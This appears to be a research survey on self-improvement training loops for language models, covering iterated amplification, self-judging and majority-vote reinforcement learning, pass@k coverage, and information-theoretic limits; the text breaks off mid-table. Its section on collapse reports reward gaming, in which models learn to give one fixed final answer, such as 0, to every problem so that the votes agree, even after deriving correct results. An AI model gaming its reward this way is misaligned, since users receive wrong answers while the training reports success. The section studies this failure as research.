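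The critics also doubt that an expert can make up for what the person asking doesn't know. A business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. Firms have long had strong reasons to close such gaps but have not found a general way to do it.

Defenders reply that copies of a model, unlike colleagues, have no careers to protect, and that economists rely heavily on conflicting interests to explain why organisations waste effort. Critics answer that small start-ups whose members want the same thing still struggle to coordinate, because working out who needs which information takes effort. The defenders' better argument is that a developer who trains one model to write clear requests and notes has trained every copy, while a company must teach its working methods to each employee. Critics accept this difference but want it tested.

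Scale is a weaker defence. A hundred rounds with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human institution has tried. But human organisations tend to coordinate worse as they grow, and a much larger size doesn't by itself show that this trend would reverse.

The proposal could still work even if splitting up tasks were inefficient, because Christiano and colleagues require only that the copies help a little, and the copies can work in sequence on tasks that can't be done in parallel. Missing context is a harder problem. If combining the copies' partial views never gives a better answer than a single copy does, the next model has nothing to learn, however many copies take part.

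The book summaries and film reviews show that lost context causes errors, but both experiments restricted context severely. The model could read only a few pages at a time, and the judges saw only brief quotations. The relay players had ten minutes each, whereas Christiano's hard case about the general relativity textbook gave each person a day. A failure under such limits is a problem for a particular procedure, and using larger pieces might overcome it. If the critics are right, though, a decomposition loop will stop improving once it can solve the hardest problems whose parts each fit in one copy's context. More training tasks and better verifiers would not raise that limit, but a model that could consider more of the problem at once might.

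## Missing or unreliable verifiers

Any amplification step needs a verifier to decide which of its outputs the next model should learn from. If the verifier can't tell better answers from worse ones, the loop trains on its own mistakes. If an unreliable verifier is causing a plateau, replacing it with an exact one should restart progress, even with the same model, problems and amplification step.

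### From agreement to collapse

When a closed loop uses majority votes as labels, answers that match the vote earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does on a single problem. If the model gives the most common answer with probability p, each update pushes p towards

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

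where β sets the penalty for moving away from the current model. The odds of that answer grow by up to a factor of e^(1/β) per update. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% if three updates each reached their target, though real updates go only part of the way. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. As long as the same answer stays the most common, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a separate proof of the same result.

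He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one problem per run, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. After 100 passes, the model's preferred answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

Up to this point, the loop does harm mainly on problems the model already gets wrong. But a model can also earn the reward by changing its answers so that they agree more easily. If every attempt ends in the same number, whatever the problem, the vote is unanimous and the reward is perfect.

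Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed this in loops with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each and trained on its majority votes. With each of three training sets, its accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems peaked at about twice its starting level. For two of the training sets, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on the true answers.

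The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. The voting run's accuracy on it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The run with true answers kept improving slowly. One of the other voting runs also collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues extended it beyond two passes through the data.

At the moment of collapse, agreement among the model's answers jumped. Its outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example with more readable outputs, from Qwen2.5-3B trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed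 of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Training on the reward had led the model to give wrong final answers to problems it could still solve.

Ordinary tuning doesn't seem to prevent this collapse. He and colleagues varied four training settings across five rewards based on agreement or confidence. Performance rose and then fell in nearly all the runs, and even with the most stable settings it collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models trained on MATH.

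### Why wrong votes can still help

Models trained on their own majority votes have become more accurate than their original votes, although an analysis of one problem at a time implies that this should never happen. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier loop in which a model's average accuracy after training exceeded the accuracy of its original vote over 64 samples.

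Their explanation is that each update combines training signals from many problems. Wrong labels on different problems tend to push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct signals share a direction and add up. Suppose a batch has B problems, a fraction ε of them have the wrong label, and each wrong label pushes about as hard as a correct signal. The size of the combined sideways push, relative to the correct update, is R, where

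R² = ε · (1 + (εB − 1)·ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)·ρ_g).

Here ρₑ measures how far the errors share a direction, and ρ_g does the same for the correct signals. The table uses ε = 0.3 and ρ_g = 0.02, which is close to a value Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Problems per batch | R if errors share no direction (ρₑ = 0) | R if errors share a direction (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

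Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but they can't remove shared ones.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the expected update under various rewards with the update from true answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority voting scored 0.997, although it mismarked 7.5% of answers. Flipping 20% of the true marks at random also left the direction unchanged. When they flipped the same share based on answer length, the score fell to 0.29, and when they flipped 31% this way, the update pointed away from the correct direction.

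They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a MATH test set. By the end, it was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would produce, even though the model had not trained on them. Training on true answers worked better. On the full test of 500 problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes and to 84.5% after training on true answers.

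Cancellation and collapse are compatible if errors start specific to each problem and later become shared. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on every problem, so no batch size would cancel it. Wilson and colleagues may have stopped too early to see this change. Their runs went through about 5,100 problems, while Shafayat and colleagues' model went through 6,400 to 9,600 before its accuracy peaked on DAPO.

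### Ways to delay the collapse

A small training set can prevent collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The loop stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. suggest that votes on a small set quickly become unanimous, leaving no signal to train on, in which case the loop avoids collapse because it has stopped learning.

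This result complicates the remedy of giving a stalled loop new problems. In a loop that rewards agreement, more problems can speed up the search for a single answer that fits them all. Improving one part of a loop may therefore do harm while another part is still weak.

Shafayat and colleagues had some success with three other remedies:

- They took all the labels from the starting model's votes and never updated them. Training became more stable, with similar accuracy, because the model could no longer alter the labels by altering its answers. But fixed labels can't improve as the model does.
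- They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. This delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of training on true answers for the whole set. It worked even when they picked the easy problems by how strongly the votes agreed, which needs no true answers.
- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at the same point.

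*Co-rewarding* describes a variant of voting that also uses rephrased versions of each question and reports that its voting accuracy stayed stable. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* likewise attributes part of the problem to rewards that depend too closely on the model's own predictions.

### Replacing the judge on logic puzzles

Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google came close to testing the verifier explanation directly in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 4B on Knights and Knaves puzzles with two or three inhabitants, and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the first round, the researchers marked a solution right if at least 60% of its judgements were "right", marked it wrong if at least 60% were "wrong", and otherwise discarded it. They then trained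 the model to prefer the solutions marked right to those marked wrong. In the comparison runs, a program marked the solutions against the true answers.

| Training | All puzzles | 2–3 inhabitants | 6–8 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 62.0% | 10.3% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% | 70.9% | 17.5% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% | 74.2% | 20.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% | 75.2% | 19.7% |
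| One exact round | 46.6% | 78.4% | 21.4% |
| One self-judged round, then one exact | 53.2% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| Two self-judged rounds, then one exact | 52.6% | 85.0% | 25.0% |

Only the marking differs in the first round, so that round isolates how much an unreliable judge reduces the gain. The gain was 9.7 points with the model's own judgements and 15.6 points with the exact checker.

The gains shrank to 2.6 and then 0.8 points over further self-judged rounds. The last figure comes from the best of four marking thresholds, and the other three scored below the second round, so the loop had effectively stalled. When Qi and colleagues used the exact checker for the third round, accuracy rose by 9.3 points. Both versions used the same model and puzzles, so the model could still learn from these puzzles and unreliable marking was holding it back.

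Their fuller comparison adds a second round on puzzles with four or five inhabitants. Using the model's own judgements in both rounds gave 44.8%, and using the checker in both gave 53.3%. A self-judged round followed by a checker round also reached 53.3%, so starting with the weaker judge did not lower the final score. The opposite order reached at most 48.0%, only 1.4 points above the 46.6% from the checker round alone. The 53.3% results aren't directly comparable with that 46.6%, because they also involved a second round and harder puzzles.

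The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-7B. One round of self-judged training raised it from 17.3% to 19.4%, while exact marking raised it to 30.6%.

Adding critique and revision to self-judgement helped larger models. The model criticised its own solution, revised it over several turns, and trained on cases where it judged the original wrong and the revision right. Gemma 3 12B rose from 47.5% to 52.8% this way, compared with 53.6% for exact marking. But the exact version appears to have had no revision step, so the two methods differ in both the judge and the amplification step. The result shows that revision can make up for most of the disadvantage of self-judgement, but not that the 12B model judges almost as well as the exact checker. Combining revision with exact marking would test how much the judge still matters.

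Revision also introduced errors. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model made almost as many harmful changes as helpful ones, and its accuracy after training was the same as before.

### When every answer can be checked

Exact marking restarted Gemma's progress, but the gains from it also shrank. The first exact round added 15.6 points, and the second, on harder puzzles, added 6.7. Nobody ran a third round, so these figures can't show where the loop would level off.

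Longer runs give clearer evidence that exact checking is not enough to sustain improvement. Wang and colleagues' Vanilla loop declined despite using true answers. The curves fitted to Bailey and colleagues' Lean loop and Khatri and colleagues' RLVR runs both predicted that progress would level off, even though a program checked every answer.

An exact checker removes one source of false labels, but it can't supply a solution when every attempt fails or choose which problems the model should try next. Missing or unreliable verifiers therefore explain some of the stall in self-judging loops, but they can't fully explain plateaus.

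### Tasks without a cheap check

Christiano designed iterated amplification for tasks where no program can replace a weak judge, so a loop on these tasks depends on how much it can improve the judge.

Qi and colleagues' results outside puzzles are not very encouraging. They trained models on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, a collection that includes proofs and science questions whose answers a program can't easily check.

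| Test | Gemma 3 4B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| MATH500 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7% | 55.1% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Word problems with tables | 84.5% | 87.4% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0% | 33.2% | 18.1% | 17.6% |

Most scores rose by less than 3 points. Doubling the training data to 40,000 examples helped little, and Gemma got slightly worse on two of the tests. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't distinguish plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning. They couldn't confirm this because they had no true answers, and so no run with exact marking to compare against. The training questions may also have been a poor match for the tests, and some starting scores left little room for improvement.

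Some evidence suggests that a judge can improve along with the model. Qi and colleagues tested how well Gemma 3 4B judged 100 puzzle solutions, half of them right. Before training, it accepted 26 of the 50 right solutions and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. After one round of self-judged training, it accepted 31 right solutions and only 9 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 55% to 72%, although nobody had given it any true answers.

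The untrained model solved 62% of the easiest puzzles, and by a rough calculation, filtering with its original judgement would raise that to about 67%. After one round it solved 71%, and by the same calculation, filtering with its improved judgement would raise that to about 89%. These estimates suggest that the model should have gained more in the second round than in the first, but it gained much less.

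The sample was small, and the actual loop learned from rejected solutions as well as accepted ones, so the calculation may be misleading. Another possible reason is that the errors that survive the first round may be mostly ones the model makes both when solving and when judging. The model could then get better at judging a mixed sample while still missing the errors that matter most for the next round. The much larger second-round gain with the exact checker fits this explanation, since the checker would catch those errors too.

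A separately trained judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward model, a model trained to score answers, and found that the expected update under its scores had a similarity of 0.982 to the correct one. The deviation is small, but it comes from preferences that apply across problems, so larger batches don't remove it. Over many steps, a model trained in a loop could learn to exploit these preferences, much as the models above learned to agree.

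*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* calls the collapse of loops that reward agreement or confidence "not an engineering problem but a fundamental limitation". That conclusion doesn't extend to every loop without labelled answers. The paper also reports preliminary results in which a model kept improving without collapse when its rewards came from checks that take less computation than solving the problem. Such checks provide information that the model's confidence doesn't, even without true answers.

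Iterated amplification would need something similar for tasks where no simple check exists. One possibility is to amplify the judge as well as the solver, by giving it more time or letting copies examine different parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues found that extra computation usually helped more when used to judge solutions than to generate them. But judging in pieces can miss mistakes. In the book-summary project, graders couldn't catch those inherited from earlier summaries.

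Labor-intensive checks could also be useful if the loop needs only a few of them. Shafayat and colleagues used 174 known answers to find the peak of a long run, and experts could spend days on each of a similar number of hard questions. That might be enough to detect when a self-judging loop has started to drift. To correct the drift, the loop would also need to learn from those checks how to judge questions that nobody had examined.

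## New ability or better use of existing ability

Even loops with exact checkers level off, so there may be a limit that better tasks and better marking would not remove. Perhaps training a model on its own best answers never leads to compounding, only to concentration, where the model more often gives answers that were already within its reach. Such a loop would stall once it had made most of the model's rare successes common.

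New ability and better use of existing ability both raise accuracy on a single attempt, so that measure can't distinguish them. Researchers therefore compare the trained model with the starting model at large k, where k is the number of attempts per problem. In a hypothetical test, half of the problems are hard and half are very hard. The starting model solves the hard ones in 10% of attempts and the very hard ones in 2%. After training, these rates are 60% and 0.5%.

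| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 36% | 52% |
| 64 | 86% | 64% |

The trained model is five times as accurate as the starting model with one attempt per problem, but the starting model solves more problems with 64 attempts, because training made rare successes on the very hard problems even rarer. Curves that cross like this suggest that training concentrated probability on solutions the model could already find. If training had made the model able to solve new problems, it would still lead with many attempts.

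### A small language with an exact checker

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) ran this comparison on a loop with no teacher. The paper uses "amplification" to mean concentration. Each task was to write a short program that transforms strings such as names, dates and email addresses. The model saw two input-output examples, and an interpreter checked whether its program also worked on unseen examples. Strozzi made the tasks by generating random programs and running them, so tasks were easy to produce and answers were easy to check exactly.

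The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B that Strozzi had already trained on programs of up to three parts. In each of two rounds, the model attempted new tasks, and the next model trained only on the programs that passed. The random program used to create a task never served as a training answer. The tests had 200 easy tasks, with up to three parts, and 200 hard ones, with up to four.

| Test | Start, 8 attempts | Trained, 8 attempts | Start, 64 attempts | Trained, 64 attempts |
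|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Strozzi ran the training four times with different random seeds. In all four runs, the starting model solved more tasks than the trained model at 64 attempts, by 6 to 13 tasks on the easy test and 7 to 15 on the hard one.

The gains also slowed in the second round. Averaged over the four runs, pass@8 on easy tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. If the gains kept shrinking at these rates, pass@8 would level off near 56% on easy tasks and 49% on hard ones, well below the starting model's pass@64. However, two rounds are weak evidence for such a projection, and not every run slowed on both tests, as Strozzi claims. The appendix shows the first run solving 76, 84 and then 92 of the hard tasks, or eight more each round.

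Coverage narrowed even though the training data became more varied, with the number of different correct programs collected per solved task rising from 2.79 to 4.05. A varied training set was therefore not enough to keep the trained model's answers varied.

Strozzi also trained a critic, a second model that chose among programs fitting both visible examples. The critic raised accuracy by 9.1 points over ordinary selection. But as the program-writing model improved, its candidate programs disagreed less often, so the critic could help less often. Strozzi used the critic only at test time, but in a loop that used it for amplification, each round of distillation would have weakened the next amplification step.

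Strozzi acknowledges that the result covers only one model, one small language and two rounds. The loop also could not explore, since it trained only on programs the model had already sampled and nothing rewarded unusual attempts. Strozzi concedes that such a loop could not have produced compounding, which conflicts with the paper's opening claim that the design would not have prevented it. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of loop concentrates existing ability, but much weaker evidence about loops that search more widely.

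### Starting models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues had already found crossing curves in RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
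|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled test accuracy and reduced coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised test accuracy by only 3.2 points and reduced coverage by 4.4 points, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Most of the loss in coverage therefore happened while the model was fitting a fixed set of problems, so a larger or changing set might have reduced the loss.

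Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics contest with 30 problems, a starting model solved 23 with many attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models outperform base models at every k when both the reasoning and the answer must be correct.

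Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of six on the AIME. The curves also cross on coding problems, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Lucky guesses are a good reason to distrust contest scores at very large k, but they can't account for all of the crossings.

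### Problems the starting model never solved

The main counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer one. By Strozzi's account, they reported higher pass@k at every k, and solutions to problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes their results as sustained expansion on some tasks and plateaus on others.

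Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's released models with up to 16,384 attempts per question in *The Invisible Leash*. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second released version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that succeeds once in several thousand attempts can solve a question in one test and fail it in the next. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the net loss.

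Results on individual tasks support parts of both positions. On one hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the base and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Training there concentrated existing ability, which was very useful. On three other tasks, including another version of graph colouring, ProRL's first version kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts shown. On a task about counting legs, it scored 28% against the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% against 40% with 1,024.

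Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models on mathematics and found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds of a different method. In each round, they found problems near the limit of the model's ability, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. After the three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than in the starting models.

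This is not bootstrapping, because it relies on a teacher. But there are very few worked solutions, which suggests that reinforcement learning can expand what a model is able to do once something supplies the first successes. The size of the gain is uncertain because two of the three tests were AIME contests with 30 problems each. Solving one more problem on either contest adds 1.1 points to the three-test average.

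*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model trained without a teacher. The model could search a small set of documents, and some questions needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Of 100 such questions, with 64 attempts of up to five steps each, the trained model solved five that the starting model never solved and failed one that the starting model had solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On mathematics problems, which were not in the training, it gained three and lost three.

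Zhai and colleagues' comparison with imitation is more convincing. They trained another copy of the model to imitate correct search histories for the same training questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine linked questions that the imitator missed, and the reverse happened only once.

Other claims of new ability rest on less:

- *KARL* (2026) describes search agents that, after three rounds, scored higher with two attempts than their starting model did with 16. That is a large gain in efficiency, but 16 attempts are too few to measure reach.
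- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a changed training objective let a 4-billion-parameter model solve three AIME problems that neither its starting model nor a GRPO-trained copy solved. The starting model also gave those solutions low probability, so they were not ones it would usually write.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began from an unfinished pretraining checkpoint. When the model had first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly concentrated.

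By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small replication in which the starting Qwen3-14B model overtook the trained one at 64 attempts, and concludes flatly that reinforcement learning doesn't expand ability. Together, the results favour the narrower claim that current training on single-answer mathematics mostly concentrates existing ability. The exceptions tend to involve several linked steps, an earlier starting point, or a little outside help.

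### Higher accuracy with less variety

The sharpening account explains why a model can improve without learning anything new. A model often gives a good answer more probability than any single bad one, even when most of its answers are bad, and training can widen that gap. If it gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, squaring these and rescaling them gives 66%, 24% and 11%. The model then gives the first answer more often, which raises its test score if that answer is right. Training on majority votes is one way to sharpen a model.

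In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared distribution sharpening with learning from a real reward, using reinforcement learning for both on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Pure sharpening brought limited gains on mathematics and could become unstable, whereas rewarding correct answers brought larger, steadier gains. Sharpening therefore explains closed loops better than it explains RLVR, where the checker adds information the model didn't have.

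Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, looked for side effects of rising accuracy. They first trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on solutions from each of four datasets, then ran four rounds in which the models learned from their own answers. Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped by the last rounds.

Wu, Li and Liu then took the problems that a later Mistral-7B model solved but its first version had missed. The first version solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts. They conclude that the loop mainly improved the model's choice among answers it could already produce. The result is good evidence for this on mathematics and programming, but weak evidence on the fourth dataset, CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options and random guessing would almost always succeed within 64 attempts.

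Meanwhile, both correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. Wu, Li and Liu call this combination of higher accuracy and declining broader abilities "self-improvement reversal".

Generalisation also suffered. After training on GSM8K, models from two of the three loops did worse on harder algebra problems from MATH. The third loop, which trained the model to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones, improved overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems. Wu, Li and Liu interpret this as a gain on easy problems at the expense of hard ones. However, they measured the gap as a share of accuracy on the easiest problems, so it can widen even when accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 20% to 30% on easy problems and from 5% to 6% on hard ones, the gap would widen from 75% to 80%.

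### Where the lost answers go

Concentration doesn't by itself reduce reach. RLVR usually aims to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution to this objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. With a factor of 10, a success rate of 1% becomes 9.2%, and pass@64 rises from 47% to 99.8%. An ideal update would therefore raise pass@k at every k, and the trained model's curve would never cross the starting model's.

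Real updates fall short of this because the model learns from a limited sample of problems and applies what it learned to all the others. Suppose a model uses method A in 90% of its attempts and method B in 10%. On typical training problems, A works 90% of the time and B works 60% of the time. If each round keeps the correct solutions and trains the next model to match them, B's share falls to about 1.4% after five rounds. Average accuracy rises slightly, but on a problem where A never works and B still works 60% of the time, pass@64 falls from 98% to 43%.

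In this example the amplification step works, and the loss happens in distillation. The model learns that A is better on average but doesn't learn to recognise the problems that need B. A loop could avoid the loss by training on more problems that need B, or by giving rare successes more weight.

Some simpler repairs don't work well. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling random enough that its answers were as varied as the starting model's, but its coverage improved only a little. A mild penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered pass@128. Taking 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128, but that run was also shorter, so the model had less time for its answers to narrow.

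Changing what the model learns from looks more promising. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. Training one to imitate the dataset's solutions preserved or increased its coverage on all six tests, while training the other with reinforcement learning reduced coverage on four. The solutions came from outside the model, so this comparison can't show that a closed loop would have kept its coverage. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* avoids using outside solutions by changing only the objective, but its evidence of wider reach comes from just three problems.

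*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) kept GRPO but showed the model another model's wrong drafts during training. Pass@k then improved at large k on the 2025 and 2026 AIME but not on the 2024 AIME, and the paper leaves the reason open. Strozzi also cites work that reduces the loss by averaging a trained model's parameters with those of an earlier version.

A loop can also keep using its earlier models. If each amplification step included 32 attempts by the starting model, a problem that model solved 5% of the time would still have an 81% chance of getting at least one correct answer, however narrow the newest model's range of answers had become. SOAR had a similar advantage because it pooled data from every round. Including earlier models takes more compute at each amplification step, but it can recover answers that the newest model no longer produces.

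### Building on answers that have become cheap

Even if no repair works and every round only makes existing answers more frequent, the loop can still move beyond its starting reach. For example, a starting model might get each step of a three-step problem right 5% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in 8,000 tries, so the model's pass@64 on the problem is 0.8%. If practice on the separate steps raises each success rate to 80%, a complete attempt succeeds 51% of the time. The whole problem comes within reach for the first time, even though practice only made the model more likely to produce steps it could already get right.

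Zhai and colleagues' search agents may be an example of this. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to training that favoured strategies the starting model already had, mainly for using the documents it found. Using those documents more reliably seems to have helped most where one search depended on another. Lee and colleagues' addition loop is a clearer example, because the model mastered sums of one length in each round and used that skill to label longer sums in the next.

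Strozzi's hard test shows that this doesn't happen automatically. The loop made programs of up to three parts more reliable, but pass@64 fell on the test that included four-part programs. Unlike the addition loop, it never moved on to longer programs, and its amplification step couldn't split up a task. The result therefore leaves open whether a loop that did either would have gone further.

In the same data, whether training helps the next round depends on how many attempts the loop makes per task. With eight attempts, the trained model solves 53% of the easy tasks and the starting model solves 46%, so the next round begins from a stronger amplified system. With 64 attempts, the starting model solves 68%, more than the trained model does, so for a developer willing to run that many, two rounds of training made the amplification step worse.

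Whether a solution is within a model's reach also depends on how many samples are allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of samples, even random text would contain a correct solution. By that standard, no training could add an ability, and AlphaGo Zero's play was within reach of the random network it started from. Iterated amplification needs a much stricter standard, because a human who consults ten copies needs most of them to be right the first time. A subanswer that appears once in a thousand attempts is useless to that human unless something can pick it out. Training that concentrates probability on it can make it usable, but the same training may discard a rare method that a later question needs.

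## Arguments that no closed loop can bootstrap without limit

Experiments can only test particular loops, so some researchers have looked for theoretical arguments that would cover them all. Such an argument could be sound without explaining the plateaus seen in experiments, because a loop might stop improving after four rounds when the theoretical limit would only take effect after a million.

### Information from outside the loop

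The best-known argument has three premises.

1. Once a closed loop has started, it receives no information from outside.
2. Processing data cannot add information about the world.
3. A model needs more information about the world to become more capable.

If all three are true, a closed loop can't make a model more capable at all.

The second premise is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let W be an unknown fact about the world, X some data, and Y anything computed from X, with or without added randomness. Then

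I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss and X is a report of it that is right 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Someone could rephrase the report or think about it for a year, but no way of guessing from that report alone will be right more than 90% of the time.

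The inequality sets a ceiling, but a model can be far below it. If the training data contain three independent reports of the same toss, each 90% reliable, the majority is right 97% of the time. A model that answers from only one of them could improve by 7 percentage points just by learning to follow the majority.

The third premise is the weak one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that results like this inequality assume unlimited computation. Its main example is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm fit in a short program, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no new information. Yet producing it took thousands of hours on specialised chips, and its knowledge of openings and tactics fills megabytes. Anyone with unlimited computation could work out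 the best move in every position from the rules, but with limited computation, having the rules is very different from knowing how to play well.

V-information puts a number on that difference. It takes a limited class V of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size, and measures how much X helps the best of them to predict Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V includes every possible predictor, the formula gives ordinary mutual information. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, and let X be the product and Y the smaller prime. X determines Y, so their mutual information is nearly 1,000 bits. But no known method can factor X on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time, so the V-information is close to zero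 for realistic predictors. If a computer did factor X and wrote the answer next to it, the V-information would jump to nearly 1,000 bits without any new observations. Processing can therefore increase V-information, although it can never increase mutual information.

Being hard to predict doesn't make data worth learning from, because random noise is also hard to predict. Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

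|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and epiplexity is this length for the chosen program. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program, and it measures what still looks random.

They tested this on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that updates every cell from its own state and its two neighbours'. They applied each rule 48 times to random rows and trained language models to predict the result from the starting row. Rule 15 gave simple patterns that the models learned almost immediately. Rule 30 gave results that looked random, and the models learned nothing. With rule 54, the models kept finding more structure as they trained. The three rules are equally short and took the same computation to run, so computation can create something to learn, but it doesn't always.

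The same reasoning applies to training loops. A model can already predict the text it samples from itself, so unselected samples give it nothing new to learn. New structure has to come from the amplification step, where search or decomposition does computation that the model can't do in one pass. If that step's results become as predictable to the model as its own answers, the loop stalls. This would fit the falling information gain that Wang and colleagues measured before accuracy peaked. But Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure a model learns will help with any particular task.

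### What computation cannot supply

How far this reply reaches depends on what settles the right answer.

| Ability | What settles the answer | What computation alone could add |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Go or chess | The rules | Everything, at sufficient cost |
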